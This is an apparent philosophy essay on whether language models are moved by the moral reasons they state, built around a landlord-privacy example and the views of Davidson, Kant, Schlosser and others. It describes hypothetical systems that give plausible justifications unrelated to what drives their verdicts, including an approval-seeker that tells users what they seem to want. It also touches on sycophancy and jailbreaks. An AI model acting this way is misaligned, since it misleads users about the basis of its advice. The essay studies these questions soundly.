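# Generating Reasons and Being Moved by Reasons in Language Models

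## Acting for a reason and stating one

Current language models readily state moral reasons, often good ones, for their advice and for declining requests. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model can reach a verdict because of the reason it states, much as a person may keep a promise because she promised. Some think it can, while others think it only writes the words people use to justify such verdicts.

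An invented case illustrates the disagreement. A landlord wants to fix his tenant's dripping tap. He writes to a language model that she is out at work and that the job would take ten minutes. He supposes he can't enter her flat without notice, but asks whether he can. Three different systems receive this message, and each replies, "No, because she must be able to rely on her privacy."

The reason-tracker's verdict depends on the tenant's interest. If the landlord had mentioned that she texted him that morning to let himself in, the answer would have been yes, but rewording his message alone would not have changed the verdict. The cue-follower's verdict depends on the phrase "without notice". The answer changes to yes if he writes "unannounced" instead. With the original phrase, it stays no even when the tenant has begged him to come at once. The approval-seeker's verdict depends on what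 the asker seems to want. This landlord sounds as if he half hopes for a no. If he had sounded impatient, the answer would have been yes, with an equally plausible reason attached.

This one exchange isn't enough to tell the three apart. If people could see how each one works, few would say that the tenant's privacy moves the cue-follower or the approval-seeker. Being moved by a reason means doing or judging something because a consideration favours it, not merely in a way that agrees with it. The dispute is over whether even the reason-tracker meets that description.

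Whether language models act on the reasons they state matters for any proposal to admit them to a moral contract, an arrangement in the tradition of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon whose parties must justify themselves to one another. The parties must also act on the justifications they offer, because if a party's conduct has some other source, the others have nothing to hold it to.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

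A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief, whether or not anyone acts on it. The phrase "counts in favour of" is Scanlon's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* reports a consensus, though not a universal one, that such reasons are facts. Before the landlord typed a word, the tenant's interest in her privacy already counted against his walking in. A dripping tap gives him some reason to enter, and a burst pipe gives him a much better one. Philosophers call each of these three considerations a pro tanto reason, meaning one that carries some weight but that a stronger reason may defeat.

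A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent in fact acts. The encyclopedia's example is a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to impose it, and a government may impose it for that reason. But a government might instead impose it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The normative reason is the same in both cases, and the government would presumably justify the tax publicly in the same way.

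There are also explanatory reasons, which explain why someone acted but need not justify the action or be what the agent saw in its favour. Othello kills Desdemona for her infidelity, which Iago has invented. His jealousy helps explain the killing, but it is not a consideration he acts on. *Stage Setting*, a chapter of the book *Normative Reasons*, has an example closer to the subject of this report, in which someone hires candidate A and gives as the reason that A has every skill the job requires. A does have those skills, and the person hiring may believe that they settled the matter. But candidate B has the same skills, and an unconscious bias against B explains the choice.

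A stated reason can be true, relevant and sincere and still do nothing to explain the decision. The person who hires A need not be lying, so the issue should not be treated as one of honesty. The cue-follower's sentence about privacy is true and relevant, but it is unclear whether "sincere" applies to it.

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is, and this disagreement bears directly on machines. According to psychologism, motivating reasons are mental states of the agent, typically a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Opponents, prominently Jonathan Dancy, hold that the consideration itself moves the agent. Othello, for example, broods on Desdemona's supposed infidelity and hardly at all on his own beliefs. Dancy adds that if motivating reasons were mental states, and good reasons are facts about the world, nobody could act for a good reason.

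Dancy's view makes it only slightly easier to say that a language model acts for a reason. On his view the reason, here the tenant's privacy, is part of the world, whatever a model is like inside. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, opponents of psychologism can grant that a consideration motivates only an agent who knows or believes it. On either view, one has to ask whether a language model has attitudes, meaning mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, or the state of taking one thing to count in favour of another.

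### Davidson's "because"

Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" gives the standard statement of the gap between having a reason and acting on it. Davidson analysed an agent's reason as a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property, paired with a belief that this action has that property. A landlord who stays out of the flat, for example, might want to respect his tenant's privacy and believe that staying out does so.

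The attitude and the belief make his staying out intelligible, but they don't show that he stayed out because of them. He may have stayed out because there was football on. In a passage reproduced in the course notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson observes that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. An account that mentions only what would make the action reasonable therefore leaves out the connection between the reason and the action. Davidson thought this connection was causal. On his view, the agent acts for the reason when the attitude and the belief cause the action in the right way, since a belief can also cause an action through a freak sequence of events.

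He was arguing against followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that explaining an action by reasons is different in kind from explaining an event by causes. *Stage Setting* reconstructs their arguments. They said that we discover causes by repeated observation but know our own reasons without observing ourselves. They also held that the concept of an action contains the concept of a reason, roughly as the concept of a conclusion contains that of a premise, whereas we can easily conceive of a cause without its effect. Finally, they argued that a chain of causes may go back forever, while a chain of reasons stops at the person responsible.

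The first of these arguments matters even to someone who sides with Davidson, because it expresses the ordinary assumption that people can report why they acted. The hiring case already gives some reason to doubt that assumption about humans. Nobody is entitled to assume from the start that a language model can report its reasons, so its stated reason should count as evidence only to the extent that there are grounds for trusting it.

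Davidson's causal answer remains contested. Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, complains that his answer has made it hard to understand how the agent's own reasons fit into the explanation of action, and she proposes a more minimal and formal account. But rejecting Davidson's theory of the "because" does not close the gap he pointed out, since the football-watching landlord still had a reason but did not act for that reason.

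### Kant's merchant

Immanuel Kant draws a related contrast in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a merchant who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child can buy from him as cheaply as anyone else. Kant denies that this honest service is enough to show that the merchant acts from duty, because a busy trade made honesty profitable. The merchant acts in conformity with duty, but for his own advantage. Velleman draws the contrast between two shopkeepers who both give correct change. The first wants to attract more customers. The second would rather keep the money, and hands it over solely because shortchanging people is forbidden.

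Kant thinks it is easy to tell acting from duty apart from acting out of self-interest. It is much harder when the agent also directly likes what duty requires, as when a warm-hearted person enjoys helping. Kant therefore imagines the liking gone. He says the man's action has moral worth only when grief has deadened his sympathy and he helps anyway. Many readers find this verdict on the warm-hearted helper harsh, and the tenant example doesn't require it. A landlord who keeps out because he cares about his tenant is moved by her interest, whether or not he would satisfy Kant. Even without accepting the verdict, we can use Kant's method to find out what an action depends on, by taking away one of the possible motives and seeing whether the action remains.

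A later passage of the *Groundwork* applies the same thought to promises. A man who keeps his word out of prudence has to consider the consequences, and Kant concedes that abandoning such a policy can sometimes be very advantageous. The man is therefore honest only while the incentives favor it. The approval-seeker is in much the same position, except that the incentive is the asker's pleasure rather than the merchant's profit.

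Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, gives a harder version of the merchant case. This merchant wants a reputation for moral goodness and has worked out that the surest way to get one is to attend carefully to what fairness requires. The fairness of the price therefore does influence what he does at each sale. Safaei finds it obvious that the merchant is not responding to fairness, yet he would count as doing so on a simple theory, which says that an agent responds to a reason when the consideration that justifies the action also motivates it.

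One can try to repair the simple theory by requiring that the consideration move the agent for its own sake. Safaei thinks this fails too, and borrows a case from Paulina Sliwa. Jean's friend has missed her bus and will be late for an important meeting. Jean rightly gives her a lift, wanting only to spare her embarrassment. But other considerations sometimes outweigh sparing a friend embarrassment, and Jean may be insensitive to them. If she would have driven her friend even then, it is partly luck that her motive matched the decisive reason. On this view, responding to a reason requires acting because the consideration is a reason and has the weight it does. Much ordinary human kindness would not meet this standard.

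### Taking something as a reason

What could it be for a person to act on a consideration as a reason? One answer, the one Davidson's theory suggests, is that a suitable desire and belief cause the action. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, objects that people can be driven by a desire while seeing nothing whatever to be said for what they are doing. Another answer is that the agent consciously weighs the considerations and acts on the result. This demands too much, since someone who grabs an umbrella on seeing dark clouds acts for a reason without deliberating. Schlosser proposes instead that acting for a reason involves taking something as a reason, and he spells out what that means. An agent takes a consideration R as a reason for an action A, in the course of practical reasoning, if and only if:

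1. the agent takes R to be the case;
2. taking R to be the case disposes the agent to do A;
3. the agent is aware of this effect;
4. the agent is disposed to give R as a reason for A when explaining or justifying actions;
5. the disposition in (4) causes the one in (2), and by no deviant route.

The agent then acts for R when taking R as a reason causes the action, through an intention to perform it.

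None of the five conditions requires the agent to think "R is a reason". Schlosser argues that people usually reason with reasons and seldom about them. Safaei agrees on this point, because most children can respond to reasons though they may lack the concept of one, and a theory that required beliefs about reasons would over-intellectualise an ordinary ability. Likewise, lacking a theory of reasons does not by itself prevent a model from being moved by the tenant's privacy.

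Schlosser wrote about human agents, but his conditions can also be applied to the three systems. The cue-follower and the approval-seeker satisfy something like the fourth, since both reliably produce the sentence about privacy when a landlord asks why. They resemble a person in Schlosser's paper who offers a consideration to others because she knows that society accepts it, although it never enters her own practical reasoning.

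The reason-tracker comes closer to meeting the conditions. Information about the tenant's interest changes its verdict, which seems to satisfy the second condition. Whether it meets the fifth is unclear, because the process that produces its justifications might be separate from the one that produces its verdicts, and its answers to a single question would not reveal this. The first and third conditions are the philosophically difficult ones. Schlosser interprets both undemandingly. The first requires only that R seems to the agent to be the case, and the third may require only that considering R directs the agent's attention to the action. But someone who denies that a language model has any attitudes will also deny that anything seems to it to be the case or that it is aware of anything.

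How much the reason-tracker lacks therefore depends on which account one adopts. Errol Lord, whose view Safaei draws on, holds that an agent responds to a reason when the action manifests know-how, a competence in using that reason. He does not require the agent to believe that she has the reason. If an agent can have this competence without awareness, the reason-tracker is a serious candidate for acting for reasons. On Schlosser's account, it is a candidate only if something in the system counts as awareness.

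### How a language model comes to write its reasons

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple computing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe its basic task as computing a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. After "she must be able to rely on her", a good model will give "privacy" a fair probability, "landlord" a smaller one, and "Tuesday" almost none.

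During the first and longest phase of training, pretraining, the network works through trillions of words of existing text and code. At each position a loss function scores its prediction against the token that actually follows. The total loss over a text x₁, …, xₙ is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

that is, the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the position adds about 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. An optimisation procedure keeps nudging the weights in whatever direction lowers the total. To write, the trained network computes its probabilities, a program selects a likely token and appends it, and the network runs again on the lengthened text.

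The network generates the landlord's answer in this way, one token at a time, so "No" is already written when it begins the justification with "because". The computation that produced "No" may already have drawn on the tenant's interest, but the order of the words is no evidence that it did.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues texts plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on sample conversations, and after that on human rankings of alternative responses, which makes the favoured sort of response more likely. Many developers also train the model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as in mathematics or coding, and this training reinforces whatever writing led to a correct result. Models trained this way usually write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that precedes the answer. Because the network takes its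 own earlier tokens as input, this reasoning can influence what follows, so reasons may at least come before the verdict.

Such a process could conceivably produce any of the three systems. "Without notice" and a refusal probably occur together often enough in writing about tenancies that learning the association would improve a network's predictions. People who rank responses see only the text, and may well prefer answers that suit them. And a network that kept track of what the tenant wanted would predict the next token better across many different stories about landlords. We can't tell from the training objective which of these a particular model has learned. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. They argue that this inference overlooks the later training and mistakes the objective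 that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

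## The objection that language models only imitate justification

The mimicry objection is that language models reproduce the form of justification without the attitudes that justification expresses. If it is right, the reason-tracker is like the cue-follower and the approval-seeker after all, because it too writes that the tenant must be able to rely on her privacy without regarding her privacy as a reason against anything.

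People who make this objection often conflate four arguments. The first is based on how language models learn, the second on what their internal states mean, the third on the many characters they can play, and the fourth on the kind of machine they are. Because these premises differ, a good reply to one argument may not answer the others.

### The argument from training

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this argument its best-known image, a parrot that strings words together by probability, in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They held that a language model produces text with no intention to communicate, no model of the world and no model of the reader's mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They also held that readers supply the meaning themselves. They were writing about systems such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had learned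 almost entirely by predicting text.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend a current version of this objection in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They argue that models write convincing explanations because their training text is full of human explanations, from which they learn, for instance, that "because" tends to introduce one. In their invented example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then says that the battery is the most likely cause based on the user's description, although the only detail the user gave was the cold. Floridi and colleagues regard the model's closing remark as a typical conversational move, learned from people who end their explanations this way.

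Applied to moral reasons, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model gets its abilities by learning to predict text.
2. A system that learns to predict text full of justifications learns how justifications read, and not how much the considerations in them weigh.
3. So a model that writes a justification reproduces the form of one without taking anything to count in favour of anything.

The second premise is the weak point. The training objective does not require a network to learn how much different considerations weigh, but the argument needs the objective to rule this out. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. Predicting stories about landlords may likewise reward a network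 for keeping track of what the tenant wants.

This reply shows only that a network could learn to track the tenant's interest by predicting text. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model may fail to learn the reasoning in its training examples. There is at least a precedent in a simpler domain. Millière and Buckner describe a network, trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello, that came to encode the position of the pieces, though apparently through a patchwork of local rules.

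### When a mechanical description debunks a mental one

A language model predicts tokens by multiplying matrices, and critics often cite these facts as grounds for rejecting any description of a model in mental terms. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this argument might succeed.

The mechanical description might make the mental one superfluous, but only if we can't accept both and the mechanical one is the better explanation. Showing that the two conflict is harder than it looks. A neuroscientist can explain in terms of nerve cells why someone reached for a glass, and few people conclude that the person wasn't thirsty. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs must either say that neurons rule them out too or explain the difference.

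It is also doubtful that the mechanical explanation is better. It is simpler, since it refers to no mental states. But "it predicts the next token" fits any output after the fact, so it can't be used to predict what a model will do next. The claim that a model can work out what people believe predicts success on a range of new problems, so it could be shown to be false if the model fails at them.

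Other critics rule out mental explanations from the start because the system lacks something that the mental state requires, such as a body or a certain history. Grzankowski and colleagues interpret the parrot argument in this way, since Bender and colleagues appeal to what was missing from the training data. These critics have to show that the missing thing is necessary and that models lack it, and neither is easy. Training on human rankings, for example, rewards a model for producing what people prefer, so it could plausibly learn to represent its readers' states of mind. This would answer the claim that language models don't represent the reader, but it would be little evidence that they track reasons, because a system that only seeks approval also needs to represent what the reader wants.

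Some mechanical descriptions do debunk the claim that a system is moved by reasons, as in the case of the cue-follower. We can predict its answers to new messages better by assuming that its verdict depends on the phrase "without notice" than by assuming that it depends on the tenant's interest. But "it predicts the next token" is equally true of all three systems, so it can't distinguish the cue-follower from the reason-tracker.

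Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism", on which it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, because on some plausible accounts those states require little more than an internal state with the right content and effects. They place rational deliberation, moral agency and consciousness among the more demanding states. Taking something as a reason doesn't fit neatly into either group, because on Schlosser's account it begins with something like a belief and a disposition but also requires awareness of the consideration's effect.

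### The argument from meaning

Floridi and colleagues observe that people who see smoke infer a real fire, whereas a model that processes the word "smoke" predicts the word "fire". This contrast concerns meaning rather than training, and it has a long history. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The man gives sensible answers to written questions without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that following formal rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. Ten years later, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which he illustrated with someone who consults a dictionary in an unknown language and goes from one meaningless symbol to another without ever reaching the things they stand for.

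If a model is in that position, its word "privacy" is about privacy only for the people who read it, and privacy can hardly be its reason for anything. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, builds this thought into an argument about moral responsibility. It applies to transformers, the network design that most language models use:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
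2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So it is a mistake to hold transformers morally responsible.

Intentionality here means being about something. It is intrinsic when a state has meaning for whoever is in it, and derived when the meaning comes from an interpreter. Keshet contrasts a person who thinks they see a dog in the yard with a thermometer that displays 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the room is at 15°C, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it is not mistaken about anything, because the reading means something only to its users and designers. An agent with commitments can also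 regard an action as its own and answer for it. Someone who lies can do this, but someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure cannot.

Keshet's title refers to the last step in generating text, in which a program usually draws the next token partly at random. The same message can therefore receive different answers. Keshet argues that randomness makes an outcome unpredictable without making anyone its author, although the variation may look like a choice among alternatives.

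He is right about that, but it settles less than the title suggests. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 97% in reply to the landlord. About three in every hundred landlords who send the same message will get some other answer, and no reason explains why those three did. But anyone who thinks that the tenant's privacy moves the model would look for its influence in the probability, not in the random choice of token. They would ask why the probability was 97%, and whether it would have fallen sharply if the tenant had texted the landlord to let himself in. A developer can also remove the randomness by having the program always take the most probable token, and this would not affect the dispute about reasons.

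Keshet extends the point to models that write a chain of thought or compare several candidate answers. He argues that they select among candidates by likelihood, consistency or an external score, not by recognising reasons as reasons. He also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pretraining, but not of the later stages in which a model writes its own answers and the training reinforces the successful ones. Such models have learned partly from the consequences of what they wrote, so it is out of date to describe them as passive summaries of other people's text. But rats also learn from consequences, so this kind of learning doesn't amount to commitment.

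The argument's central claim is that models lack intrinsic intentionality. Millière and Buckner review the main replies philosophers have given. Some start from the theories of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, on which a name refers to a thing through a chain of uses leading back to it, even when the speaker knows almost nothing about it. Models may inherit such chains from the people who wrote their training text. Others hold that a word's meaning is its role in a web of inferences. This view suits words like "justice", which have no obvious object to point at, and text contains plenty of evidence about those roles.

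Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière make a further proposal that is relevant to the thermometer example. On many theories, a state can be mistaken if it has the function of carrying certain information, and a learning process can give it that function. Training on human preferences favours internal states that help produce factually accurate answers. If so, a state of the network could misrepresent whether the tenant had agreed to a visit, by a standard that training set independently of the landlord.

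These replies make it plausible that a model's words and internal states are about tenants and privacy. They don't show that anything has meaning *for* the model, which is what Keshet demands. Some philosophers who accept inherited reference agree with him, and hold that the outputs are meaningful only because the human text was. But Keshet leaves open what would make a state meaningful for its owner. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and suggests that language models may lack contact with the world through the senses and the body. He complains that models that also take in images and sound make limited use of these inputs and rely mainly on text. This limitation is a matter of degree, and engineers may well change it.

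His reply to philosophers who see free will as responsiveness to reasons has a different weakness. He accepts their view but says that statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern a model's behaviour. This assumes that the two descriptions cannot both be true, and he gives no argument for this. His observation about consistency is stronger. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another write a justification for breaking one, without treating either as binding.

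### The argument from role play

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues offer an explanation of why a model can argue both sides so easily. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), they compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre who has not settled on a part in advance. The conversation so far is compatible with many characters, which the paper calls simulacra, and the model maintains all of them as possibilities, weighted by probability. The landlord's message could open an exchange with a cautious solicitor, a housing campaigner or an easy-going friend, and each new token narrows the range.

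Shanahan and his colleagues recommend this way of speaking because it lets people use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" without mistaking the system for a person. A critic can turn it into an argument against the model's having any reasons of its own:

1. A language model can voice the reasons of whatever character the conversation calls for.
2. The reasons a performer gives in character are not thereby the performer's own.
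3. A language model has no standpoint apart from the characters it plays.
4. So none of the reasons that a language model states are its own.

A model's ability to argue for many positions does not by itself show that it only imitates justification. A barrister can argue for either side, and a novelist can give a murderer's reasons convincingly, but both have opinions of their own. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a model has no standpoint apart from its roles. This is plausible for a base model, which will continue a sermon as readily as a ransom note. It is less clearly true once developers have trained the model to answer as one particular character, usually a helpful assistant.

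In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to act as a judge who follows precedent, then asked it who it was. It replied that it was "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate a judge. When they altered the network's internal activity to steer it away from its assistant character, it said it was the gavel and the scale of justice. So the assistant character seems to persist beneath an assigned role, and to depend on something in the network that an experimenter can alter. But these are selected replies from one older model, and they concern how it describes itself rather than how it judges.

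A stable character removes one ground for saying that the reasons belong to nobody. Millière and Buckner note that instability across differently worded prompts is also a standard objection to crediting models with beliefs, so more stability would weaken that objection too. But stability can't show that the character's stated reasons affect what it does. The cue-follower is perfectly stable, since it refuses every landlord who writes "without notice" and always does so in the same considerate tone.

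The force of the objection also depends on what the model is pretending to do. An actor can play a soldier without being brave, because nobody is shooting at him, but an actor who plays a chess master and has to find the winning moves himself against a real opponent must actually play chess. If judging a landlord's request is like showing courage, a model can imitate a scrupulous adviser's judgement without judging anything. If it is like playing chess, a model that reliably gives the adviser's verdicts in new cases has to do whatever reaching them requires, and that is still judgement even if we call it role play. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal role, will favour the comparison with chess.

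### The argument from architecture

In the preprint *Agency and Architectural Limits* (February 2026), Sarma argues that no amount of further training could make language models do more than imitate justification. A courtroom recording and a witness may both produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene". The recording can only be accurate or inaccurate, while the witness has an obligation that she can keep or violate. Sarma thinks language models are like the recording because they are optimisers, and the argument does not rely on claims about consciousness.

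Sarma sets two conditions for being governed by norms. The first, incommensurability, is the ability to treat certain boundaries as fixed, however large the benefit of crossing them. The second, apophatic responsiveness, is the ability to stop altogether when such a boundary is under threat, even if continuing would score better. The alarm that triggers the stop must not itself rely on reasoning, because it would then depend on the capacities it was supposed to check and would need a monitor of its own, and so on without end. Sarma compares the alarm to the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove.

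The argument can then be set out in four steps:

1. A system is governed by norms only if it holds some boundaries as untradeable and can halt outright when one is threatened.
2. A system can do neither if the maximisation of a single score determines every change in its state.
3. The maximisation of a single score determines every change of state in a language model that has learned from human feedback.
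4. So norms do not govern such a model.

Sarma illustrates the second step with a model whose reward includes 100 points for accuracy and 10 for the user's satisfaction. The model will give up accuracy once doing so gains it 101 points for satisfaction. Sarma takes models' familiar tendency to agree with users' mistakes as a sign of this trade-off. This tendency also fairly describes the approval-seeker.

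The third step rests on a confusion between training a network and using it. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to raise a score. When the landlord writes in, the weights are fixed, and the network ordinarily computes its answer by whatever procedure training has left in it, without using the reward. The program may pick the most probable token, but that is not the same as picking the token with the highest reward.

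Sarma makes the same point about human beings. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but people do not consider it when they act. They are "adaptation-executors", with mechanisms that evolution shaped and that now run by their own logic, so Sarma concludes that human beings escape the argument. The same defence seems to apply to a trained network. To deny this, Sarma would have to show that selection over generations can produce a mechanism with its own logic but gradual adjustment of weights cannot.

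A single training score also doesn't guarantee that the finished network will trade off every consideration against every other. A developer can use one score to train a network to tell even numbers from odd, and a network that has learned this properly will still call seven odd when the user wants a different answer. Current models may not hold moral boundaries in this way. People regularly find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get models to produce what they otherwise refuse, and Sarma rightly treats this as evidence that the refusals are only strong preferences.

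People also give way under pressure. Sarma says that a person who does so still has the capacity to stop but fails to use it, whereas a model never had the capacity. Yet Sarma also holds that outside observation can show only that this capacity is absent, never that it is present. The same lapse is therefore taken to prove that a model lacks the capacity, but not that a person does. This difference in treatment depends on the claim that models are optimisers through and through, which is the claim in doubt.

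Even if every step of the argument were sound, its conclusion would cover only part of morality. The tenant's privacy is a pro tanto reason not to enter, and a burst pipe outweighs it. A landlord who refused to enter while the ceiling came down would be showing poor judgement rather than integrity. Someone can be moved by a consideration while weighing it against others, so a system without absolute boundaries might still be moved by the tenant's interest, although it would be a bad candidate for duties that allow no exceptions.

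The comparison with a recording also overlooks an important difference, which is that the reason-tracker's output is not fixed in advance. A lawyer can ask a witness what she would have seen if the street lamp had been out, but a recording plays back the same words whatever anyone asks. The reason-tracker would have given a different answer if the tenant had agreed to the visit, though it may still lack the witness's obligation to tell the truth.

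### What a fluent justification is evidence of

None of the four arguments proves that language models lack the attitudes that justification expresses. But the argument from training contains a sound point about evidence, which needs no premise about what models can't learn. Let A be the hypothesis that a system has the relevant attitude, here that it takes the tenant's privacy to count against entering, and let J be the fact that it writes a good justification mentioning her privacy. Bayes' theorem gives

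P(A | J) / P(not A | J) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(J | A) / P(J | not A)].

The left side is the odds of A after the justification has appeared. These equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the justification's probability with the attitude to its probability without it. If the two probabilities are about equal, the ratio is close to one and the odds hardly change.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts by giving A a probability of 20%, and that a system with the attitude would write the justification 95% of the time. If a system without the attitude would write it 10% of the time, reading the justification should raise the probability of A to about 70%. If a system without the attitude would write it 90% of the time, the probability should rise only to about 21%.

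Language models are much closer to the second case. Their training text contains a huge number of justifications, including many about landlords, and people who rank responses tend to favour answers that come with reasons. A model could therefore learn to supply a suitable reason even if that reason played no part in its verdict. Grzankowski and colleagues, who resist most attempts to debunk mental descriptions, concede a similar point about consciousness. They accept that training on human reports of experience plausibly explains how models can produce such reports, and that this explanation competes with the claim that the models are conscious.

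This is no evidence that the attitudes are absent, since a system that had them would write much the same thing. A more eloquent justification doesn't help much either, because the training text also contains eloquent justifications. The sentence about privacy gives the landlord almost no evidence about which of the three systems answered him, and a whole page of similar justification would give him little more.

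## The functionalist reply: responding to reasons as a pattern of dependence

The landlord can test which of the three systems answered him by changing the facts in his message and seeing whether the answer changes. Most critics would agree that this gives him better evidence than the sentence about privacy. Functionalists make the stronger claim that responding to reasons is nothing more than reasons-tracking. A system tracks reasons if its verdicts reliably change as the relevant considerations change, and stay fixed when only irrelevant things change.

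Since the mimicry objection concerns attitudes, the reply has to begin with what an attitude is.

### Attitudes as causal roles

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects, rather than by the material that realises it. Suppose a landlord believes that his tenant is out. Seeing her leave for work would normally cause this belief. The belief will lead him to go round now if he wants to avoid disturbing her, or to wait until the evening if he wants to talk to her. Functionalists hold that whatever state in him plays this role is his belief that she is out. In a human being it is a state of the brain, but something quite different might play the same role in a Martian or a computer.

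*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) applies this view to AI. Sekatskaya argues that a system has beliefs and desires if its internal states have the same causal roles as human beliefs and desires. She leaves consciousness aside. Opponents of functionalism, such as David Chalmers, hold that a complete account of causal roles would still leave out what experiences feel like. That objection applies to reasons only if being moved by a reason requires feeling or awareness, which Schlosser's third condition may require.

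Taking something as a reason has a causal role too. If the landlord takes his tenant's privacy as a reason not to enter, he will look for another time or ask her permission, and he will object if the letting agent lets himself in. If a burst pipe forces him to enter anyway, he will probably apologise afterwards. A state with none of these effects would not be the attitude of taking her privacy as a reason, whatever he said about it.

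### What language models represent and how they act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think having these requires both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, and they find the case for representations strong. Philosophers have proposed various conditions for an internal state to count as a representation: carrying information about the world, affecting what the system does, taking part in something like ordinary reasoning, having a structure that mirrors what it represents, or owing its existence to a selection process such as evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can meet all of these conditions.

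Their main example is the network trained on transcripts of Othello games. Researchers trained a much simpler program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might succeed by computing the board itself from some trace of the moves, so the researchers edited the internal activity that seemed to encode a square. The network's predicted moves changed accordingly. The network also did equally well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data.

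Goldstein and Levinstein also mention less favourable results. Some models have incoherent internal maps of a city, and others learn "A is B" but can't then generate "B is A". They concede that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions to some degree, but reply that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

This makes it reasonable to think that a language model could represent whether the tenant has agreed to a visit, but it is not yet evidence that the model takes her agreement to matter. A burglar can also keep track of whether she is at home and what she would mind without caring whether she agrees.

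Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have the right dispositions to act. The answer depends partly on which theory of belief and desire is correct. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, also require internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing the behaviour.

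Interpretationists can point to coding agents, language models that use software tools to carry out long programming tasks. These agents break a goal into smaller ones, write and test code, and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation of this behavior appeals to what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. One objection is that users set the agent's goals, and another is that an agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's argument that current training gives models only shallow tendencies, which shift with the prompt. The objection about goals seems the weakest of the three, since an employee's goals also come largely from other people.

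Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability across differently worded prompts as potentially the most serious threat, because it makes it hard to see a model as pursuing any single goal. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, they suggest, a model may have a single stable goal beneath its varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user. A model with that goal would be the approval-seeker. It really would want something, but its stated reason, the tenant's privacy, would not be what moved it.

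Representationalists are better placed to settle the matter, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. But belief may also require a system to mark some of its representations as true and to use that mark when generating text. Some researchers claim to have found such a mark in language models, but others, including Levinstein, dispute their methods.

### Fischer and Ravizza on control

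A system might have beliefs and desires and still be unable to respond to reasons, like a person acting under a compulsion. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an influential account of the difference in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They argue that for a person to be morally responsible for an action, it must come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. They use "mechanism" to mean the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit.

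Fischer and Ravizza concentrate on the mechanism because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt devised. In one version for language models, a developer attaches a filter that would turn any "yes" to the landlord's question into a "no". The reason-tracker produces a "no" itself, so the filter does nothing. The landlord could not have received any other answer, but it would be odd to credit the answer to the filter. They would ask what the process that actually produced the answer would have done, without the filter, if the reasons had been different.

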